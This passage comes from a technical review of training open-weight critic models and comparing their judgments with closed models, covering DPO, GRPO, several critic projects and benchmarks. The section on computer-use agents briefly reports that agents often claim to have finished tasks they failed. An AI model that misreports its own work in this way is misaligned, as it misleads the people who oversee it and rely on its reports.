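where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the right judgment and $\alpha$ is 1. The second term guards against a weakness of DPO, which considers only the gap between the two sides. If the log-probability of the right judgment falls by 1 and that of the wrong one by 4, the gap widens by 3 and the DPO loss improves, even though the critic has become less likely to write the right judgment. The extra term penalizes that fall.

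Atla used other critics to filter this critic's training data. It scored the examples in four of the largest datasets with ArmoRM, an open-weight reward model, and removed those below a threshold set for each dataset after trial runs. It then prompted a model to find critiques that contradicted their own verdicts. These made up 0.8 percent of the correct judgments and 23.7 percent of the incorrect ones, probably because it is hard to argue well for something false. Atla removed the contradictory critiques only from the correct judgments.

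The final training run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, which would cost less than $400 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Trial runs and generating the critiques would cost extra.

The critique's writer already knew which verdict to defend, so the critique may justify the verdict plausibly without showing a good way to reach it. In Self-Taught Evaluators, by contrast, the critic had to reason to the right answer without knowing it. Selene Mini's known verdicts also depend on the public datasets. *Atla Selene Mini* gives the weakness of older generating models as a reason for excluding older datasets, so at least some of the newer ones probably contain model-written data too.

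### Rewarding the right verdict

Wang and colleagues discarded every wrong judgment, but reinforcement learning also uses wrong judgments, by making the critic less likely to repeat them. *J1* and *RM-R1* each describe a critic trained this way. *RM-R1* is by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the Chen and Li of AlpaGasus. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a family of critics called FARE with a simpler method, which they offer as a lighter alternative to reinforcement learning.

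| Critic | Starting models | Training examples | Judgments sampled per example | What happens to wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 made-up pairs | 5 | Training makes them less likely |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B | 64,000 pairs, after a warm-up on just under 9,000 | 7 | Training makes them less likely |
| FARE | Qwen3 8B Base, gpt-oss-20b | 2.5 million examples | 4 | The developers discard them |

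J1's developers trained it without human ratings, using pairs of responses in which one is labelled as worse. For 17,000 WildChat instructions, the worse response answers an altered version of the instruction, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. For 5,000 competition mathematics problems, it reaches the wrong final answer. According to *J1*, DeepSeek used far more data to train its 27-billion-parameter critic, DeepSeek-GRM, with 1.27 million examples for fine-tuning and then 237,000 for reinforcement learning.

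Suppose the instruction in one training step asks for 15 percent of 80. Response A gives 12 and response B gives 15, so the known verdict is A. The critic judges the pair five times.

| Critic's reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 0.15 by 80 and gets 12 | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| Prefers B's longer explanation | B | 0 | −1.22 |
| Takes 10 percent, adds half of it and gets 12 | A | 1 | +0.82 |
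| Thinks A sounds more confident | A | 1 | +0.82 |
| Miscalculates and gets 15 | B | 0 | −1.22 |

The advantage measures how much better a judgment did than the others on the same pair:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for judgment $i$, and $G$ is the number of judgments, here 5. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a right verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = 0.82. J1 and RM-R1 both use this method, which is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If all five verdicts are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the critic learns nothing from the pair.

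Training then adjusts the critic's weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

- $|j_i|$ is the number of tokens in judgment $i$.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the critic now gives to token $t$ of that judgment, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the judgment.
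- $\epsilon$ limits how far one batch of judgments can push the critic. RM-R1 uses 0.2.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the critic has drifted from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

If the critic originally gave a token in the first judgment a probability of 0.50, raising that probability improves the training objective only up to 0.60, where $\rho$ is 1.2. For a token in the second judgment that also started at 0.50, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.40.

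RM-R1 gives a wrong verdict −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the advantages. In the example, the mean reward would become 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.98, so the advantages would still be 0.82 and −1.22. *J1* reports slightly worse average results after adding a penalty for wrong verdicts, but if its advantages follow this formula, the drop was probably due to chance.

The choice of which verdicts to reward can matter more. A critic that always picks the first response is right half the time if the order is random. J1 therefore put both orders of each pair in the same batch, and in one version rewarded the critic only if it was right in both, so a critic that always picks the first response gets no reward. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 37 to 29 percent on one test set.

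Another version of J1 scores each response separately, from 0 to 10, and is rewarded when the better of two responses gets the higher score. This is convenient for a threshold filter, but scores of 9 and 8 earn the same reward as scores of 2 and 1, so the scores may be no easier to compare across instructions than a reward model's. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for training critics so that about 80 percent of the responses they score 0.8 are correct. A filter could then use the same threshold for chemistry questions and geometry problems.

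### Closed models in the warm-up

RM-R1 relied on closed models before its reinforcement learning began. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding verdicts alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability, so they first fine-tuned it on judgments written by other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter reached the wrong verdict. The team gave the incorrect drafts and the correct verdicts to OpenAI's o3, which rewrote the reasoning to fit.

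They also trained versions without this stage, starting from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output. Training these versions requires no closed model to write judgments. J1 applied reinforcement learning directly to an ordinary Llama model, so training on a closed model's judgments first is not essential, although it may help.

RM-R1 first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric with a weight for each item and compares the responses against it. For reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and programming, it solves the problem itself and then checks the responses against its solution. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided having FARE solve the problem first, because a critic that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct response, and because solving a problem is often harder than checking an answer. Solving first seems safest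 on problems the critic can reliably solve, which a developer can test on a sample with known answers.

Training pairs with known verdicts can also contain accidental clues to the verdict. Chen and colleagues took most of their pairs from the public dataset Skywork Reward Preference. In about 30 percent of that dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting token that marks the start of a chat turn, and the accepted responses did not. A critic could have earned full rewards on those pairs by looking for the token. Chen and colleagues removed them, and other developers who use the dataset need to do the same.

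### Training on a critic's own correct judgments

FARE is trained in a similar way to Self-Taught Evaluators, but on a much larger scale. From the five judgments in the example, it would pick one of the three correct ones at random, train on it by supervised fine-tuning and ignore the rest. Training on each new batch continues from the latest version of the critic instead of restarting from the original model. Within a batch, training starts with the examples the critic judged correctly most often. Xu and colleagues chose this method because reinforcement learning takes more computing power and can be unstable, which makes it hard to run on millions of examples.

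About 1.4 million of the examples came from existing datasets, with labels from people and from frontier language models. Xu and colleagues produced the rest with two methods that need no critic. In the first, a program inserted an error, such as an extra argument, into a correct function call. In the second, 12 models answered questions with known answers, up to 20 times each, and the known answers showed which attempts were right. The second method trains the critic on mistakes that models actually made, which are closer to what a filter has to find than an answer to the wrong question.

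The training examples cover five kinds of judgment, including comparing two responses, scoring one response and finding the wrong step in a solution. Xu and colleagues also removed the written reasoning from a fixed share of the training judgments, so that the critic can give a verdict without writing out its reasoning when asked. Selene Mini's developers did the same with 30 percent of theirs. Skipping the reasoning could save a lot of computing time in a large filtering job, since J1 writes about 500 tokens before each verdict when it compares responses.

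No closed model wrote the judgments that FARE was trained to reproduce, but frontier models supplied some of the older labels, and the larger FARE critic starts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### When nobody knows the right verdict

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can determine the correct verdict. *JURIST* (2026), for example, trains a critic to choose between solutions to programming problems and runs the solutions on test cases to see which choice is correct. No person or closed model has to label anything, but the labels are only as reliable as the tests.

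Even then, a correct verdict doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. In the example above, the judgment that A "sounds more confident" gets the same advantage as the two correct calculations. With only two responses, a critic that guesses is right half the time, so training will reward a lot of bad reasoning. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking the critique as well. A language model reads the task and both responses and lists up to five decisive points that a good comparison should address. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, checks how the critique deals with those points. This second model isn't shown the critic's final choice, so it can't give credit just because the verdict is right.

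Rubrics can also help where no program can check the answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Rubric ARM and RUBRIC ARROW alternate between training a model that writes rubrics and training a critic that applies them. The critic in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) can run up to three short programs while it grades, for instance to count words or check a calculation. It learned to do this from a teacher model's records, which include the programs and their output. The critic must still use judgment for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an essay is interesting.

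For writing and other open-ended tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests rewards based on whether a critique is useful. In one version, the critic comments on a response, a second model revises it, and a third model compares the two versions without seeing the comments. The critic gets 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the versions are about equal and 0 if it is worse. This rewards comments that improve the response, but the third model decides what counts as better. The developer therefore needs a good critic to train another, and if the first is a closed model, training the open critic still depends on a closed model.

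The same problem arises in languages with few human judgments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter critic for Indian languages that reasons about two responses, scores them and picks the better one. Its developers have compared its verdicts with labels from other models, but not yet with the preferences of people who speak those languages. If they used it to filter Hindi instructions, they would not know whether Hindi speakers would have kept the same examples.

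## Do open critics give the same verdicts as closed ones?

The fine-tuned critics of 2023 matched GPT-4 only on data like their own training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Each critic's developers had reported results close to GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's on their own test set. The study also ran each critic on the others' test sets and on MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations.

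| Critic | JudgeLM's test (% right) | PandaLM's test (% right) | Prometheus's test (correlation) | MT-Bench (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

The largest drops came from changing the format of the task. Prometheus was trained to score single responses, and it did very badly when it had to choose between two. Its result on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6 to 54.2 percent when it scored each response separately and the scores were compared. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare responses and were poor at scoring single ones. Auto-J was trained on both formats and lost the least, and it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

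The fine-tuned critics also tended to choose the wrong response when it looked better. LLMBar, another benchmark, tests this with four sets of response pairs in which the wrong response is, for instance, longer or more fluent. The critics chose correctly in 17 to 47 percent of these pairs, depending on the critic and the set, while GPT-4 did so in 64 to 77 percent.

The open critics had also largely stopped following new instructions, which would have been a problem for a developer who wanted to filter for one quality. When Huang and colleagues told Auto-J to check only for made-up facts, it did no better than with its usual prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not reason before giving a verdict, even when prompted to. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68 to 41 percent.

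Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the language models into classifiers for one task. To check this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size that cannot generate text, on the same data. It did nearly as well as the larger critics on most of the test sets. On Prometheus's test, its scores correlated at 0.95 or more with those of two larger critics trained on the same data, but at only 0.62 with GPT-4's. The trained critics had apparently learned the patterns of a particular dataset, so their high scores on matching tests were weak evidence of how they would do on other tests.

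### Which of these findings still hold?

All four critics were built on models from 2023 or earlier, and each learned one or two formats. Newer critics train on more varied data. FARE, described in the previous section, learned five kinds of judgment, so a change of format should hurt it less.

Training a critic on one subject can still make it less accurate on another, but by less. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate critics, each on one subject, from a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. Training on mathematics raised accuracy from 86.6 to 96.4 percent on mathematics and from 86.8 to 91.6 on programming, but lowered it from 71.9 to 68.9 on safety. Training on programming lowered accuracy on safety by about four points. Training on safety raised accuracy on all three subjects. The critics always compared two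 responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also work in a new format.

Fine-tuned critics are no longer consistently worse than closed ones. Two benchmarks give more detail, although their published results are from 2025.

### RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a critic can pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The 1,865 instructions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth set has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, the critic should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Programs checked the responses to precise instructions, and people checked the mathematics, so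 the benchmark mostly measures whether a critic is right, not whether it agrees with a closed model.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests critics on hard questions with known answers. The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions on academic subjects, logic, mathematics and programming several times each. They kept questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one to make 350 pairs. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so they are similar in style, and the critic has to find the mistake.

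| Kind of critic | Best on RewardBench 2 (mid-2025) | Best on JudgeBench (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, open weights | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 84.1% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 64.3% |
| Prompted, open weights | None in the top 21 | DeepSeek R1, 73.1% |
| Prompted, closed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.5% | o3-mini on its high setting, 80.9% |

A fine-tuned critic with 8 billion parameters beat every closed model on RewardBench 2, but on JudgeBench the best fine-tuned critic scored far below both a closed model and an open-weight model with no special training as a critic.

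The difference seems to depend on how much reasoning the verdict takes. Even on RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 percent on mathematics, against 77.6 for the Skywork critic. Skywork's lead came mostly from staying on topic (98.4 against 80.5), along with safety and factual accuracy. Skywork's critics here are reward models, which write out no reasoning, while DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini reason at length before giving a verdict. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a critic was usually close to its accuracy at answering the same questions. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6 percent of the questions and judged 56.6 percent of the pairs correctly.

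The fine-tuned critics of 2023 did even worse on JudgeBench than in Huang and colleagues' tests. PandaLM scored 13 percent, the three sizes of JudgeLM 25 to 36 percent, and Auto-J 37 percent. Whether these scores are worse than guessing, as Tan and colleagues say, depends on the scoring. They showed each pair in both orders and gave no credit to a critic that contradicted itself, so a critic that guessed afresh each time would score only 25 percent. Most of these scores therefore reflect inconsistency more than a preference for wrong answers. The rule favours reward models because they score each response separately.

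Fine-tuning did help when the model stayed the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9 percent when prompted to judge. A Skywork critic fine-tuned from it to compare responses scored 53.4 percent, and a Skywork reward model based on it scored 62.3 percent.

JudgeBench scores have probably risen considerably since then. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B at 87.4 percent on a version of the benchmark that adds pairs written by Claude. If the scoring was the same, a prompted open-weight model has beaten the best closed-model result from early 2025, though closed models have improved too.

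Prompted open-weight models have also caught up with the weaker closed models at judging images. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers tasks that mix text and images, Qwen3-VL-32B reached about 64 percent accuracy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and above GPT-4o's 59 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 66 to 75 percent, and people exceeded 90 percent.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *RewardBench 2*, recommends using such benchmarks to choose a filter in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, provided that developers look at the scores for their own domain. The evidence comes from a closely related task, in which Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Developers make a similar choice when they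 build preference pairs, but the test doesn't show whether the scores a model gives to responses are comparable across instructions, as a threshold filter requires.

### Judging computer-use agents

The strongest recent evidence for open critics comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), which tested critics on records of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. The critic reads the task, the agent's written reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task. Three people independently labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43 percent of the records.

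Sun and colleagues tested 27 prompted models as critics. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 89.7 percent, with GPT-5.5 just behind. Two large open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, scored within four points of Opus. Small open-weight models did much worse.

They also trained two critics, called OS-Shepherd, from Qwen3.5 models. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 86.1 percent, up from 76.7 percent before this training. Its new score equals the average of the 17 closed models they tested, but that average is a modest standard because it includes small, cheap models and GPT-4o from 2024.

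Overall accuracy does not show a difference that matters for filtering. The last column below shows what would result from filtering these records with each critic, calculated from the shares of successes and failures the critic recognized. The hard set is 284 records that Sun and colleagues chose mostly because people had disagreed about them.

| Critic | Kind | Accuracy | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard set | Failures among the records kept |
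|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompted, closed | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 14% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Fine-tuned, open | 86.1% | 86.0% | 57.6% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Prompted, open | 85.9% | 79.2% | 42.1% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prompted, open | 76.7% | 59.9% | 14.1% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Prompted, open | 69.4% | 46.3% | 1.5% | 41% |

OS-Shepherd-9B and Kimi K2.5 are almost equally accurate, but OS-Shepherd would let through fewer failures because Kimi's mistakes are mostly failures that it accepts. Most of the critics, including many closed ones, also lean toward accepting failures. They tend to accept an agent's claim that it has finished. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every failure.

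Judging all 1,019 records cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The 35-billion-parameter OS-Shepherd was slightly less accurate than the 9B version overall but slightly better on the hard set. For this task, training seems to have mattered more than model size.

OS-Shepherd's abilities carried over to other tests better than those of the critics Huang and colleagues studied. On three older benchmarks of computer use, both versions beat every other open model that Sun and colleagues compared them with, including Qwen3.5-397B. It was mainly OS-Shepherd's strictness that carried over. It caught more failures on two of the benchmarks but recognized slightly fewer successes on the third, and its average over successes and failures barely changed. Because all three benchmarks involve computer use, they don't test whether OS-Shepherd could judge an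 essay.

OS-Shepherd-9B was much weaker than GPT-5.5 at grading quality. Sun and colleagues asked critics to rate successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the request. With each rating level counted equally, GPT-5.5 gave the right rating 63.5 percent of the time and OS-Shepherd-9B 49.0 percent. A developer who wants to keep only the most efficient successful runs would still do better with the closed model.

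OS-Shepherd also depends partly on closed models. Several strong critics labelled its training records, and Sun and colleagues kept those on which the critics agreed. Sun and colleagues don't name the critics when they describe this step, but the most accurate models in their tests were all closed.

### Judging psychological safety

Open models did far worse in *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, August 2026), a study of 3,000 chatbot replies to simulated users seeking emotional support, companionship or coaching. The critic rates each reply from 0 to 5 on six qualities, such as empathy and crisis handling, and separately answers whether the user is in a crisis.

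Keeman and Keeman tried seven open-weight models with a prompt and no further training. Three often produced output that a program could not read. Llama 3.1 8B gave readable output for only 22 percent of the replies, Mistral Nemo for 47 percent and Gemma 2 9B for 56 percent. Three others, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, followed the format but gave nearly every reply a 4 or a 5. Over all 3,000 replies, Qwen3 14B caught 1.8 percent of the failures.

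Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped, because Qwen3 14B's ranking was essentially unrelated to that of the closed models. The rank correlation between its overall scores and theirs was 0.01.

Google's Gemma 4 26B was the exception. It followed the format, used the low end of the scale and had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the closed models on a smaller sample, but it caught only 31 percent of the failures in that sample.

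A "failure" in these results is a reply that three closed models together scored below a set limit. Keeman and Keeman also argue that these models can't be trusted, so the exact percentages for the open models are hard to interpret. But Qwen3 14B would look bad by almost any standard. When a chatbot encouraged a user to depend on it, the closed models gave the chatbot 0 or 1 for respecting boundaries, while Qwen3 14B gave it 5.

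The closed critics were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Keeman and Keeman call them frontier models, although two are smaller, cheaper versions. The critics' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.40 on the overall score and 0.24 on empathy. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it allows more than two critics. All three critics tended to reward warm but empty replies that a psychologist scored low.

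Of the three critics, Gemini was faulted most harshly. It flagged poor handling in 9.7 percent of the crisis replies, while Claude flagged it in 30.8 percent. Gemini also gave top marks to a reply that failed to direct a user at immediate risk of self-harm to any help. Averaging the three critics' scores, a common remedy for individual bias, carries some of Gemini's leniency into the result.

Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two critics did, but much of that gap looks like general leniency. Based on the average scores Keeman and Keeman report, Gemini scored about 0.7 points higher than the other two across all replies. They attribute the 0.99-point gap to self-preference, which probably overstates that bias.

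To fix this, they trained Gemma 4 26B as a specialised critic. They combined the closed models' scores, and for each quality they gave more weight to the models whose judgments they trusted most after comparing them with the psychologist's. The table shows how closely Gemma's scores matched these combined scores before and after training. The first two rows use the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls when one critic is consistently more generous than the other.

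| Measure | Gemma 4 26B, prompted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Whether there is a crisis (kappa) | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Failures caught | 22% | 49% |

The fine-tuned critic recognized 92 percent of crises, but it missed half of all failures and became slightly worse at judging advice and boundaries. Most of the missed failures involved boundaries, and only about a tenth involved crisis handling. Claude and the GPT model were closer to the corrected scores on the overall score, at about 0.82, which is expected because those scores are partly their own.

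These gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the critic was probably trained on most of the test replies. The comparison covers all 3,000 replies, and Keeman and Keeman describe only the 173 that the psychologist scored as kept out of training. They acknowledge that a single psychologist, who also helped design the test, is not enough to validate the critic, and a study with more human raters is under way.

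### Why did open critics succeed in one study and fail in the other?

Age and size explain part of the difference between open models. The six that failed on psychological safety have at most 14 billion parameters, and all are older than Gemma 4. In Sun and colleagues' study, the prompted Qwen3.5 models improved steadily with size, from 76.7 percent at 9 billion parameters to 82.2 at 35 billion and nearly 86 at 397 billion. But the older Qwen3-VL-235B reached only 74.0, less than the newer model with 9 billion. A developer choosing a model to prompt should probably prioritize recency over size.

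Keeman and Keeman attribute the failures to agreeableness more than to a lack of ability. They argue that ordinary chat training makes models agreeable, and that an agreeable critic rarely gives low scores. Their evidence that size doesn't matter is thin, since it rests mainly on Qwen3's 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions behaving alike. The training results support them better, because both models improved without becoming larger. A short round of fine-tuning more than doubled the share of failures that Gemma caught, and OS-Shepherd's share rose from 60 to 86 percent with training.

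Fine-tuning for the task has a similar effect in creative writing, where there is no single right answer. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter critic's agreement with a larger reference critic from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. They also found that the critic with the better verdicts often did not produce the better student (discussed in the next section).

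The kind of question matters too. People can check the record to see whether an agent saved a file, but it is much harder to settle whether a reply shows real empathy, and the closed critics themselves disagreed about that. In both studies, critics did better on yes-or-no questions than on graded ones. Keeman and Keeman's three closed critics reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a user was in crisis, twice their alpha for the overall score. A developer may therefore get more reliable verdicts by asking an open critic several specific yes-or-no questions than by asking for one score out of 5.

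Format failures are the easiest to fix. Software for running open models can often force the output into a required form, and newer models make fewer formatting mistakes. But a perfectly formatted verdict can still be worthless, as Qwen3 14B shows.

An open critic also doesn't have to match a closed one on every example, because closed critics don't always match each other. The best critics in Sun and colleagues' study agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71. Rerunning the same critic on the same record, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts. Differing from GPT-5.5 on 8 percent of examples is therefore not enough reason to reject an open critic. The developer should check whether most of those differences are bad examples that the open critic accepts.

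### Sending uncertain cases to a closed model

Huang and colleagues didn't recommend abandoning fine-tuned critics. They proposed using one for every example and asking GPT-4 to judge again wherever the critic was unsure, a method they call CascadedEval. It measures uncertainty by the average entropy of the critic's output:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the verdict, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the critic gives token $v$ at position $t$. If the verdict is a single token and the critic gives "A" a probability of 0.95 and "B" 0.05, the entropy is 0.20. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. Huang and colleagues then subtract the entropy of the same verdict under the original model, before it was trained as a critic. The difference should show how much of the critic's confidence comes from that training, and so whether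 the example resembles the training data.

They sent GPT-4 the half of the examples on which the critic was less confident. The averages below cover four test sets, including one on safety that neither critic had trained for. The third column shows the accuracy expected from sending a random half instead, which is the midpoint between the critic's accuracy and GPT-4's.

| Fine-tuned critic | Alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Least confident half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 for everything |
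|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

The confidence measure adds about three points. Most of the improvement comes from having GPT-4 judge half the examples. With a stronger open critic, a developer could probably send far fewer examples to GPT-4.

The method has drawbacks that matter more in filtering than in evaluation. The developer still pays for half of the closed model's verdicts, and the privacy risk and the provider's terms still apply to that half. The method also can't catch a critic that is confidently wrong, which is a danger with critics that accept nearly everything.

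A developer filtering training data can also drop the uncertain examples, whereas an evaluator has to reach a verdict on every response. When Sun and colleagues built OS-Shepherd's training data, they discarded the records on which their critics disagreed and still kept about 85 percent. This avoids paying for a second opinion, but the discarded examples are likely to be the hardest, and a student model may need some of them. If so, the developer could have the closed model or a person judge only the hard examples.

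## Does the student suffer when an open critic does the filtering?

Comparing critics' verdicts doesn't show how much their disagreements affect the student. While building Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had five critics label the same responses, trained a student on each set of labels, and found little difference between the students.

### The Tülu 3 comparison

Tülu 3's preference data come from an updated version of the method behind UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback as having about 64,000 instructions, each with responses from four models. The pool of 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones such as Falcon-40B, and GPT-4 scored the responses. Lambert and colleagues used newer models. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of open and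 closed ones to write the responses. For some instructions, the SFT version of Tülu 3 wrote one of the responses. GPT-4o gave each response four scores, and the response with the highest average became the chosen response.

Averaging limits how much any one quality can affect the outcome, so even a critic that notices every error can choose a response that contains one. For example, a response with a factual error might score 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 4 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, for an average of 4. It would beat an accurate but less helpful response that scored 4, 3, 4 and 4, for an average of 3.75.

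Lambert and colleagues compared critics on 10,000 random instructions from UltraFeedback and their existing responses, changing only the critic. The table's average covers 12 benchmarks, including the three shown separately.

| Critic | Weights | Average | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Programming (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 80.7 |
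| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 81.4 |

The larger Llama produced as good a student as GPT-4o did. The smaller Llama produced the weakest student, and over half of that student's deficit came from IFEval and AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval's standard judge, but the student trained on its labels had no advantage on that benchmark.

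The way the pairs were made probably helped the weaker critics. When GPT-4 and Falcon-40B answer the same question, most critics can tell which answer is better. Drawing the rejected response at random from the lower-scoring ones also limits the effect of critics' mistakes. If a critic swaps the best and second-best responses, the second best becomes the chosen one, but the pair is still in the right order two times out of three, because only one of the three possible rejected responses is better.

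The 0.7-point gap between the best and worst critics may still matter, because preference training adds little to the average score. An early version of Tülu 3 scored 55.7 before this stage. If the comparison started from a similar model, GPT-4o's labels added about 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B's added about 0.9, a gain over 40% smaller.

The gap could also be noise. Lambert and colleagues report one student per critic and no error bars. In a related experiment, training for one pass through the data instead of three raised the average from 53.4 to 57.3, more than five times the gap between critics. The critic comparison also used far fewer instructions than the final 8-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 271,000 preference pairs. A larger dataset might widen or close the gap.

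All five critics were general-purpose models with a grading prompt. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) tested small models trained for the task. Students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters did about as well with a small critic's feedback as with human feedback, and sometimes better. The critic's size made little difference, and a small trained critic could be more useful than GPT-4 with a prompt.

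### A larger loss in repeated training

Tsai and colleagues published a less reassuring comparison in November 2026, using experiments from 2024. Their student trained for three rounds. In each round, it wrote five responses to every instruction, and a stronger model supplied a sixth. The critic scored all six together, each from 0 to 6. Every response that scored at least 5 became a chosen response, normally paired with each response that scored at least two points lower. The student then trained on these pairs with DPO and began the next round with new instructions.

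They ran this once with GPT-4o as the critic and once with an open-weight model from the student's own family, either Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large 2. The table gives the students' length-corrected win rates against GPT-4o and against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Student | Opponent | Before training | GPT-4o as critic | Open critic | Share of gain kept |
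|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 38.7% | 103% |

Tsai and colleagues conclude that the scoring does not require a closed model. Both students improved a good deal with open critics, but the Llama student may have gained only about half of what it could have.

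The size of that loss is uncertain. GPT-4o judged the final students, so it may have favoured the ones trained on its own preferences, and each result comes from a single training run. The correction for length is also puzzling, because it is meant to remove the advantage of long answers but widened the lead of the student that wrote the longer ones. Without the correction, the Llama student with the open critic kept 94 percent of the gain against GPT-4o and 77 percent against GPT-4.

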